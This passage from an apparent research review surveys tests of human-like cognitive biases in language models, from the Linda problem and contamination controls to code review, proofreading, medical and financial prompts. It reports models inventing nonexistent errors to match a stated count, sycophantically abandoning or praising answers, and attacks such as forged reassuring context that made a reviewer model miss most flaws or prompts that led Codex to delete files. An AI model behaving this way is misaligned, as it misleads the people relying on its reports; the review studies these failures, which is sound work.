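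A task called hindsight neglect is the best-known example. It was one of the winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest in 2022 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Each question describes a bet and its result and asks whether the person made the right decision. Imagine that Anna takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and she wins. The bet was a bad one, since it loses $89 on average:

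0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

The correct answer is that Anna made the wrong decision, but because she won, larger models were more likely to answer that it was right. People also judge decisions by their outcomes, so models seemed to become more human-like as they got larger.

However, the prompt began with several solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. "Approve of the bets that won" fitted these examples just as well as "approve of the bets with a positive average". The larger models may have been better at picking up a pattern from examples, and picked up the wrong one. OpenAI reported in its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 solved the task almost perfectly, although the trend among earlier models suggested that it would do worse than all of them.

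Improvement on one kind of problem doesn't guarantee improvement on others. Tang and Kejriwal report in their review that GPT-4 was the only one of seven kinds of model to avoid intuitive errors on Palminteri and colleagues' new versions of the Linda problem and the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also describe a study by Chen and colleagues of 18 biases in business decisions, in which GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but, in several situations, more biased. GPT-4 tended to prefer certainty and avoid risk when the answer was a matter of preference. The two results are compatible, because being better at probability doesn't determine how much risk to take.

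A model can also improve on a famous problem more than on others like it. For *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, Peruchini and Teixeira (2024) gave the short version of the Linda problem to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 68 times each in April 2024. ChatGPT was right 98.5% of the time and Gemini 92.6%. They then described Mary, a student of natural sciences who is a vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs, and asked whether she was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause. ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 42.6% and Gemini's to 58.8%.

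Both chatbots had often mentioned the original experiment when answering the question about Linda, so they may have recognised the question. But they failed differently on Mary. Another 32.4% of Gemini's answers were inconclusive, usually because they rated the two options equally probable or contradicted themselves, and only about 9% clearly committed the conjunction fallacy. Counting the inconclusive answers as biased would have made Gemini look far more human-like than it was.

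All of these models are now old. The most systematic evidence on whether such findings last comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), by Owen Queen and James Zou at Stanford. They chose 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

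By this measure, 22 of the 50 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. Most of the expired ones were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, making up references and overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. Those that lasted mostly involved preferences and judgement. For example, when models rate other models' work, they now favour their own answers more than in the original study, and their praise depends more on what the user seems to like.

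If the classic biases follow the same pattern, conjunction errors and wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem should fade quickly, since a more capable model can work out the correct answers. Anchoring and framing effects could last longer on questions that have no correct answer. For example, a better grasp of probability doesn't determine how much to allocate to promoting a service package.

In *Bedre KI-modeller gir ikke automatisk bedre vurderinger* ("Better AI models do not automatically give better judgements"), an August 2026 column for the Norwegian edition of *Computerworld*, the researcher Magne Jørgensen similarly warned that biases might carry over to each new model. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2010, some software developers estimated how much work a project would need. Others estimated how much they could finish in a short period, such as a week, and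 then how much work would remain. The median estimates for the whole project were 220 hours for the first group and 85 for the second. Jørgensen thinks the short period may have acted as a low anchor.

In 2025 other researchers repeated this experiment with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, using descriptions of work from real software projects. Anchors affected the models as they had affected the developers. Jørgensen doesn't find this very strange, because a model has little information about how long an unfamiliar project will take and so uses the only number it has.

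He was more hopeful about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because he thinks it depends more on how companies choose to train their models. His example was an early version of Claude, which changed its answer 86% of the time when asked, "Are you sure?" Queen and Zou support him on this point, since they found that the earlier result, in which models abandoned correct answers when challenged, no longer held. But they also found that models had become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers, which is the same sort of failing where there is no correct answer to defend.

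Jørgensen's evidence about anchoring is out of date, however. All three models were at least two years old when he wrote, and he was warning about their successors. The problem is common. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, points to an April 2026 journal article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. As a partial remedy, Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, suggests looking for behaviour that many models share instead of ranking models that will soon be obsolete. The anchoring result fits that standard well, because it appeared in models from three different companies and in most of the 20 models in the battery. Whether the models of late 2026 still show anchoring depends partly on how developers have trained them to reason. Researchers could find out by giving them Jørgensen's two questions about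 the same projects, in several wordings.

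## Experiments that separate bias from memory of the literature

Contamination, the presence of test problems in training text, makes language models' answers to the classic problems hard to interpret. If a model answers that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, it may have judged probability by resemblance, as people seem to do. It may also have repeated an answer that its training text attributes to people, or recognised the experiment and given the answer expected of a subject. A correct answer is just as ambiguous, because a model can learn that the answer to the Linda problem is "bank teller" without being able to apply the conjunction rule to other cases.

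Psychologists similarly worry that human participants may guess what an experimenter expects and behave accordingly, though this worry may be exaggerated. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results.

Models can often recognise experiments from their instructions. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave six recent models the instructions from 576 studies that use language models to simulate social behaviour, and asked what each study was testing. The models were right 65% of the time, compared with 51% for older models in a smaller pilot. They recognised games and social dilemmas from economics in 84% of cases, but studies of cognitive bias in social settings in only 43%. A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge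 when it takes part in one. To find out, researchers have to change what the model can recall or recognise and see whether its answers change.

### Same logic, different details

The simplest control is to reword a problem without changing its logic. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a model that has memorised a published question should do better on the original than on a paraphrase, while one with the skill should do equally well on both. Binz and Schulz's altered vignettes and Suri's new problems were early uses of this control.

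Models are sensitive to wording even when they haven't memorised anything. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly. Researchers therefore need to count answers that change from wrong to right as well as those that change from right to wrong.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, did this with 500 new conjunction problems. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes, and "token bias" is their name for a predictable change in a model's answers when someone changes words that don't affect the logic. They put a solved example before each problem. In one version the example was the original Linda problem, and in the other it was the same problem about someone called Bob. Let n₁ be the number of problems that a model solved only after the Linda example,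 and n₂ the number it solved only after the Bob example. If the name makes no difference, n₁ and n₂ should be about equal, and

z = (n₂ − n₁) / √(n₁ + n₂)

should rarely fall outside the range from −2 to 2. For GPT-4 Turbo, n₁ was 110 and n₂ was 13, so z was −8.7 and accuracy fell by 97/500, or about 19 percentage points. For Mistral Large the numbers were 286 and 18, a fall of 54 points. GPT-4o showed no effect when it answered directly (14 and 18), but its accuracy fell by about 8 points when it reasoned step by step.

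This result probably means that the name "Linda" made the models more inclined to use the conjunction rule, which nearly every text about Linda explains. It doesn't show that they were reciting the answer to the Linda problem, because the questions were new in both versions. Without the name, the models often failed to apply a rule that they could apply with it, which Kahneman and Tversky would have called an error of application.

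*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a starker contrast. Researchers gave an AI decision model called Jev a conjunction problem about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev answered the famous original version correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. Jev's success on the original clearly did not predict how it would do on the edited version. Because the test used only one edited version, the 500 wrong answers show that Jev was consistent on that question, but they don't measure how often it commits the conjunction fallacy.

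Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight recent models on well-known probability paradoxes and disguised versions of them, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most models solved the originals almost perfectly, but accuracy on the disguised versions was over 20% lower on average. The models did worst without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem through the disguise, so the drop may understate how much they relied on memory. The drop may also overstate this reliance, since a disguise can make a problem harder to follow. Avena and colleagues left one problem out of the comparison for that reason.

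### When the remembered answer is wrong

Researchers can also keep the familiar wording and change the logic, so that the remembered answer becomes a mistake. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, added to the sketch of Linda that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second option is certain, because the sketch states it. But o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, chose "bank teller". It identified the question as the Linda problem and explained the conjunction rule, although neither option was a conjunction.

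A person who judged by resemblance would have answered this question correctly. The model got it wrong because it had learned the correction to a human bias and applied it where it didn't fit. If the researchers had counted only right and wrong answers, they could have mistaken this error for the conjunction fallacy.

Malek and colleagues similarly changed 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. o1 solved 87% of the originals but only 60% of the easy versions, and its successor o3 solved 88% and 74%. These figures exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the instructions for writing the easy versions were to check that large models still gave the old solution and to try again if they didn't.

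The researchers also moved 64 of the easy versions to new settings, to see whether the models could solve them without the familiar wording. o1's accuracy rose from 50% to 59% and o3's from 75% to 80%. This comparison has a flaw too, because the researchers kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that rewrote it could solve it. The solutions are better evidence. In 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

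Avena and colleagues reversed the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant hoping for a car picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to do this. If it hides the car, he had a one-half chance of doing so. The chance of winning without switching is therefore

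(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Several models recommended switching. This isn't the usual human mistake, which is to think that switching makes no difference.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) connects these failures to memory more directly. Researchers gave nine models familiar riddles and matched versions that looked like riddles but contained no trick. When a model had memorised a riddle more strongly, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to answer the version without a trick correctly. If memorised riddles were simply easier, the models should have done better on both versions.

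### Naming the experiment

Rewording a problem doesn't show whether a model is adjusting its answers to fit what is expected of an experimental subject. To test this, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied both the content of the task and how the prompt presented it. The content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The prompt either named the experiment, for instance by telling the model it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presented the same task as routine. Bose also varied whether the prompt gave the model a personality, and ran every combination 20 times with 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two further experiments that Bose judged unsuitable for language models.

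The table shows results for four effects in gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, when Bose gave it no personality. Conformity is how often the model repeated the wrong answer of five scripted participants when matching the lengths of lines or, in the invented version, strings of symbols. Framing is the share of sure choices when outcomes were gains minus the share when they were losses. Sunk cost is how much more often the model continued a failing project after money had gone into it. The last column gives Bose's figures for people.

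| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

gpt-oss-120B would have seemed far more conformist than people if Bose had run only the named textbook version, but it never followed the group when the name was left out. When it did conform, its output sometimes gave the correct answer first and then stated that it was going along with the others, so it had not simply misjudged the lines.

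Two of Meta's Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But when the prompt named it and also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials and only 3.8% of invented ones. We would expect this gap if the model was recalling Asch's experiment. Under the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of textbook trials and 85.8% of invented ones, so its conformity depended less on the textbook details.

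The framing effect also appeared only when Bose named the experiment. When the experiment was named, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option on the textbook disease problem 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a gap of 61.9 percentage points. On an invented problem, the gap was 78.7 points. Memory of Tversky and Kahneman's percentages can't explain the larger gap, though the model may have learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce a difference. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the particular stories may have caused the increase.

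The unnamed version showed no framing effect, but the test might have missed a small one. The model chose the sure option almost every time under both descriptions, so a slight shift in preference towards the gamble might not have changed any choices. A more attractive gamble could reveal a smaller effect. The sunk-cost questions may also have been too easy, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. However, Bose notes that Pagliaro's study of eight models also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

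In a fifth experiment, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between members of two groups, and it often refused. Naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were supporters of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% when a coin toss had created the groups. Favouritism can be measured only in the remaining answers, and the refusals may have removed different kinds of answer in each version. Bose almost missed the refusals because the software didn't recognise their curly apostrophes and counted these responses as unreadable.

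The study has two main limits. Bose tested four of the five effects only on gpt-oss-120B, so the differences between the effects may be specific to that model. And telling a model that it is a participant in a conformity experiment may amount to an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving some tasks the wrong name, but has not yet run this test. If the model stopped conforming when the prompt called the line-matching task an anchoring study, it would seem to be following the name. If it still conformed, the mention of any experiment might be enough for it to recognise the task.

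Whichever explanation is right, the 83.3% figure is a poor guide to how the model behaves when nobody mentions Asch. Malberg and colleagues found strong bandwagon effects in several models without naming any experiment, so we can't conclude that models ignore other people's opinions in ordinary use. The imaginary managers in their tests faced decisions with no correct answer, whereas anyone who can compare the lines in Asch's task knows that the group is wrong.

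### When following an anchor is reasonable

Anchoring depended on whether gpt-oss-120B could already answer the question, not on the name. The anchor had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but the model more or less repeated it when asked about invented quantities. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be a sensible use of the only information in the prompt.

We can make the argument precise. Suppose your own knowledge suggests the value K, and you treat the anchor A as a rough report of the true value. Let u be your uncertainty about K and v your uncertainty about the report, both measured as variances. Under standard assumptions, the best estimate is a weighted average:

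estimate = (1 − w) × K + w × A, where w = u / (u + v).

Two different anchors then produce estimates that differ by w times the distance between the anchors, so the anchoring index is w. The index is close to 0 if you know the answer, because u is close to 0, and close to 1 if you know nothing, because u is very large. Bose found both results. The formula gives the human average of about 0.49 when the two uncertainties are nearly equal.

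The argument fails if the anchor carries no information, like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. A fair test for a model would also use a number identified to the model as random, and a question it can partly answer. (If it had no relevant information, repeating a random number would be no worse than any other guess.) Bose's experiment had no questions that models could partly answer. Together with Malberg's battery, it supports the claim that many models move their estimates towards a number they are given when they don't have the answer, but neither study shows that doing so is a mistake.

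### Biases that remain

The case for a human-like conjunction error is stronger, because no amount of uncertainty justifies breaking the conjunction rule. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 400 problems from short stories, news reports and lists of symptoms. In one, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty, and the model must judge whether she is more likely to buy food or to buy food because of some further fact. The added fact was relevant in one version of each problem and irrelevant in the other. GPT-4o answered 360 of the problems correctly only when the fact was irrelevant, and 5 only when it was relevant.

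Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were not reasoning, but Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in people, who made fewer errors when the added detail no longer fitted the description. The problems were new and the prompts didn't name the conjunction fallacy, so the models were probably not reciting the literature. It is more plausible that they misunderstood the question, since an option with "because" can sound like a request for the best explanation. The errors also depended on the prompt, and GPT-4o made almost none when three solved examples preceded each problem.

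*Meaningless is better* (2024) supports the same interpretation. The researchers replaced the words likely to cause a bias with meaningless identifiers, and the models did better. An identifier can't resemble a description of a person, so the replacement is similar to asking about Linda without describing her.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, also persists in some models when the problems use invented words. *DERELAB* (2026) used such problems to test whether models correctly revise a conclusion when they receive new information. It measured how much more often a model was right when the information agreed with its previous answer than when it disagreed. On one kind of problem the difference was 0.935 for GPT-5.1, which means the model was almost always right when the information agreed and almost never right when it disagreed.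 Gemma-4-MoE showed no measurable difference on the same problems.

Memory of the literature may matter less for experiments that are not famous. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday reasoning. They used the squared correlation (1 is a perfect match) to measure how closely each model's average answers matched people's. On experiments presented as text, the best model scored 0.59, while two halves of the human participants matched each other at 0.93. Models that could recite the published results should have matched people more closely, although a poor match on average doesn't rule out recall in particular experiments.

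Step-by-step reasoning can remove errors that recall cannot fix. On the problems with invented words, Qwen3-32B's confirmation-bias score fell from 0.670 to 0.008 with extended reasoning. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which six models counted letters in real and invented words. Without reasoning, the models correctly counted the w's in "waspbewwy" 53% of the time and the r's in "raspberry" 82% of the time. With a high level of reasoning, those figures rose to 97% and 100%.

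## Tests of working tasks and of consistency

A company that uses a language model to review code needs to know whether the model makes errors in that work similar to those found with the Linda problem, while its answer to the Linda problem itself matters little. Several groups of researchers have therefore applied Tversky and Kahneman's method, changing one detail of a question to see how the answers shift, to tasks such as programming, proofreading and diagnosis. Contamination is less of a worry in these tests because a model may have seen the original programming problem or exam question in training, but not the misleading detail that the researchers added.

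### From human biases to programming errors

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, turned the method into a general procedure. They tried it on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write computer programs, and on a similar model from Salesforce called CodeGen. Their framing experiment went as follows:

1. Take a known human bias. In a framing effect, people respond to something about the description that shouldn't matter.
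2. Guess a matching failure. Codex might base its program on irrelevant material in the prompt.
3. Change the prompt but keep the task the same. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated piece of code in front of each problem.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls.
5. Check that the output bears the mark of the predicted failure, in this case a line copied from the unrelated code.

The last step is important because accuracy can fall for many reasons. The model might have made more errors just because the prompt was longer. That explanation is much less likely if the wrong programs contain the irrelevant line.

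The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks with tests that a correct program must pass. The unrelated code was the start of a different task followed by one line, such as a command to print "Hello world!" or "raise NotImplementedError", which marks a function as unfinished. Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but between 2.4% and 10.6% with the extra code in front, depending on the line. It copied the line into its own program 81% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% when the line wasn't in the prompt.

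To test for anchoring, they first showed Codex a flawed solution to the same problem. It began with the first few lines of a correct solution and then went wrong, for example by looping through the inputs and printing each one. Codex then had to continue from those correct lines. When the prompt gave it at least one correct line, between 32% and 61% of its programs included the unwanted loop, and between 26% and 44% included the print command. Many of these programs were not copies of the flawed solution, and a few worked despite the loop. This looks like anchoring, since Codex moved towards the wrong solution, often without copying it.

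Jones and Steinhardt used two other human biases to look for further failures. Codex sometimes squared its inputs before adding them when the task was to add them first, an error they linked to that order being more common in its training data. They also used the procedure to write prompts that made Codex delete files it should have kept.

The name "framing" fits the first experiment only loosely. The two versions of the disease problem describe the same programmes, but adding an unfinished function to a file changes what a reader should expect to come next. Codex had learned to predict how files continue, and a file that starts with one unfinished function may well contain others. Copying the line could therefore have been a reasonable prediction, though it was a useless answer. This doesn't undermine the procedure, because Jones and Steinhardt used human biases to guess where a model might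 fail, and such a guess can be right even if the model fails for a different reason. Codex is long obsolete, but later studies follow much the same steps.

### Code review and proofreading

Companies now use language models to check new code for security flaws. The model's input often includes more than the code, such as who wrote it, what an earlier scan found and how someone worded the request. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on code in three programming languages, changing only this surrounding information. To test for a halo effect (letting a good impression of one quality influence judgements of others), they attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. To test for framing, they changed the stated purpose and consequences of the review. To test for anchoring, they told the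 models that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable.

All eight models changed some of their verdicts. Average susceptibility, based on how far verdicts shifted between the reassuring and alarming versions, was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. Most models found fewer flaws when the context was reassuring, but some did the opposite for the halo effect and anchoring.

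Shahriar and colleagues found that an alarming context made models readier to call code vulnerable but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. In a hypothetical review of 50 flawed programs and 50 safe ones, a model might flag 30 of the flawed programs and 20 of the safe ones after a reassuring message, but 40 and 30 after an alarming one. It would catch ten more flaws but raise ten more false alarms, and the share of its warnings that were correct would fall from 60% to 57%. In the study, models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw, although a ten-word limit on explanations may have held back their reasoning.

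Shahriar and colleagues think that none of this context should matter in a security analysis, but that is too strict as a general rule. If a reviewer can't tell whether some code is safe, the author's experience is relevant evidence, much as the number of Blue cabs is relevant in the cab problem. It may also be reasonable to flag code more readily when asked to look for threats than when asked for a routine check. The better reason to ignore the context is that an attacker can fake it. When the researchers forged a reassuring description and scan report in a simulated review system, a model missed up to 97% of the flaws it had previously caught.

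Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, studied anchoring in proofreading. Six models looked for errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven known errors, from a collection of essays. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two.

Four of the models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, reported between 3.28 and 3.74 more errors when the stated number was higher. Dividing by four gives an anchoring index between 0.82 and 0.94, well above the human average of 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. The comparison isn't fair, because Jacowitz and Kahneman only asked people whether a quantity was more or less than the anchor, whereas Yang stated the number as a fact and told the models to find that many errors. Yang accepts that the models may have been following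 an instruction. Two of Google's Gemini models had an index of only about 0.04 or 0.05, but they weren't more accurate. They missed two or three errors per passage whichever number they were given.

The consequences are easiest to see in one passage with four errors. GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt didn't mention a number. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o reported the same error and invented five more, including spaces before punctuation marks that weren't there. Some evaluations score a proofreader only on the number of errors it reports:

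score = 2 × (the smaller of the reported and true numbers) / (reported number + true number).

GPT-4o's score on this passage doubled when it invented five errors, from 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4 without the number to 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8 with it. In a follow-up with 83 passages, giving the models the true number raised their average score by 0.22, but a measure of whether they made the right corrections rose by only 0.04. Yang recommends that evaluators keep the expected number out of the prompt and check which errors a model has found.

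### Medical questions with a misleading sentence

BiasMedQA, the best-known medical test of this kind, adds one misleading sentence to a multiple-choice exam question. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, took 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and wrote seven such sentences, each giving a different reason to choose a wrong answer. In one, most of the doctor's colleagues believed the wrong answer; in another, doctors most often made that diagnosis in similar cases; in a third, the patient was convinced of it.

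All six models did worse with these sentences. The one about colleagues reduced accuracy the most, by 24.9% on average, and the one about common diagnoses reduced it by 18.2%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.7% with the sentence about common diagnoses, and GPT-3.5's fell from 49.7% to 23.9% with the one about colleagues.

The names of the biases are misleading here. Schmidgall and colleagues call the sentence about colleagues a test of "false consensus", which they define as overestimating how many people share one's beliefs. But the model is told that the colleagues agree, so it does not overestimate anything by following them. The sentence about common diagnoses gives the model something like a base rate, and the model errs by using it. The doctors at Harvard made the opposite mistake of ignoring such information. BiasMedQA measures how much a false hint sways a model's answers,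 which is still worth knowing because patients and colleagues do give doctors false hints.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes a more realistic version, in which six models held simulated consultations with patients who had wrongly diagnosed themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, and GPT-3.5 lost 39. The researchers also ran the last check in Jones and Steinhardt's procedure by comparing the models' wrong diagnoses with the patients' own. If the patients had only distracted the models, about a third should have matched by chance. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5, so the patients' beliefs were biasing the models' diagnoses.

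More capable models did better in both studies, but newer models still vary widely. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) gave the BiasMedQA questions to eight models and converted each model's loss of accuracy to a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.76, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.61, GPT-4.1 0.48 and DeepSeek-V3 0.08. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, also scored 0.61, perhaps because a weak model has fewer correct answers to lose. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), hints of the same kind also lowered several models' scores on questions about treating HIV.

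*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), by contrast, found almost no change in first-choice accuracy when biased suggestions were given to a system in which several models work together on a diagnosis. The researchers found the point in each of 50 cases where the system was most vulnerable and inserted a suggestion there. The system's first choice was correct in 50% of cases without a suggestion, 50% with one meant to cause anchoring, 48% with one meant to cause confirmation bias and 52% with one based on representativeness. A difference of two percentage points is a single case. The test gives no sign of a large effect on the first choice, but with so few cases it could easily have missed a moderate one.

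A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from a model should probably leave their own guess out of the first prompt. They should probably leave out colleagues' guesses too, because the sentence about colleagues reduced accuracy the most in BiasMedQA.

### Legal and financial questions

People often include an assumption in a question without noticing. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models go along with such assumptions, using 294 legal, 200 financial and 100 medical cases and 162 episodes with simulated robots. The researchers gave nine publicly downloadable models dozens of versions of the question about each case.

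In one legal case, someone wants to take a national chain to a small claims court, but the local branch has closed. The models had to classify this problem, and the correct category is "courts". They had to answer "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", as well as the same two questions about the wrong category, "consumer". The right answers are yes, no, no and yes, so a model that always answers yes gets half right. Other versions add a reason that points to the right category or a wrong one.

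Kim and colleagues found that a model could have high average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. This can happen without any framing effect. Each case has about 63 yes-or-no versions on average, so a model that got each version right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer all 63 correctly in only 0.95⁶³ ≈ 4% of cases. A gap in accuracy between questions that name the right category and those that name a wrong one would be stronger evidence of a framing effect, and the design also lets researchers measure that gap.

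Some of the answers scored as correct are also debatable. One version asks whether the small-claims case is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". Kim and colleagues count "yes" as wrong because the reason given is a bad one, but the case is still a courts question, and a lawyer might well say yes. As with the Linda problem, we can't call the answer an error until we know how the person or model understood the question.

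*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports a study that is closer to the original disease problem. The researchers gave nine OpenAI models identical financial information in ten scenarios, described either positively or negatively, and sent each model 900 prompts. According to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), one scenario described a firm as keeping 77% of its clients in a year or as losing 23% of them. Each figure implies the other, so a model that scores the firm differently depending on the wording shows a framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

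The effect was strongest and most consistent for client retention and for drawdown, which is how far an investment falls from its peak. An analyst who used one of these models to compare two firms could prefer the one whose report was worded more positively. The institute recommends that investment firms vary the wording, measure how much the output changes, and have a person review any decision with serious consequences. The scenarios were hypothetical and all the models came from one company, so other models might behave differently.

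For Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026), researchers put 25 investment questions to 48 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They reported framing effects, anchoring, loss aversion and sunk-cost effects. The sunk-cost finding conflicts with Bose's and Pagliaro's results, perhaps because the questions were different. Sirmans, one of the researchers, concluded that AI "thinks like a human", but human-like answers to 25 questions can't show that.

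### Checking answers against one another

Most of these tests need either a known answer or two versions of one question. A coherence test can use entirely different questions, provided that logic or probability connects them. The conjunction rule is the simplest example. A more demanding one is the identity

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B),

where "A or B" includes the case where both are true. To see why it holds, let A be "it is rainy" and B "it is cold", and count the days in a year. If we add the rainy days to the cold days, we count the days that are both rainy and cold twice. The right-hand side also counts them twice, once in "A and B" and once in "A or B".

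Suppose a model gives these probabilities for a random day in England: 0.5 for rainy, 0.4 for cold, 0.3 for both and 0.7 for at least one. The first two add up to 0.9 and the last two to 1.0, but the sums should be equal. At least one of the four answers must be wrong, though we can't tell which without weather records. A test of the conjunction rule would not have revealed the error, because 0.3 is smaller than both 0.5 and 0.4.

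In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used eight identities of this kind to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, half about English weather in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. Zhu and Griffiths asked for each probability separately, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

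The models were incoherent in a particular way that psychologists had already seen in people. We can reproduce it by assuming that someone starts with coherent probabilities but pulls all of them towards 0.5. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths discuss, a person considers N examples and combines them with a prior expectation of strength β. An underlying probability θ then becomes, on average,

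(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The table shows what happens to a coherent set of probabilities.

| Statement | Underlying probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Rainy but not cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The first identity still holds, since 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.34 − 0.58 = 0. It adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so the distortions cancel out. But a day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold but not rainy, so the probabilities of those two cases should add up to the probability of a rainy or cold day. The reported probabilities add up to too much, since 0.50 + 0.18 − 0.58 = 0.10. If we split the rainy or cold days into three kinds (only rainy, only cold, and both), the error doubles to 0.26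 + 0.18 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.20.

People's average answers show this pattern. The error is near zero when the added and subtracted terms balance, positive when there is one extra added term, and about twice as large when there are two. All four language models showed the same pattern. The larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones, but none was perfectly coherent. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1, as people's do.

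The pattern is not very specific, however. As Zhu and Griffiths note, someone who answered 0.5 to everything would also produce it, with errors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their data also can't distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from a rival theory in which people reason correctly but random noise disturbs their answers. Pulling estimates towards the middle can also be sensible. Someone who has tossed two coins twice each and seen only heads would be unwise to say that both are certain to land heads next time.

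### Chess, forecasts and bail

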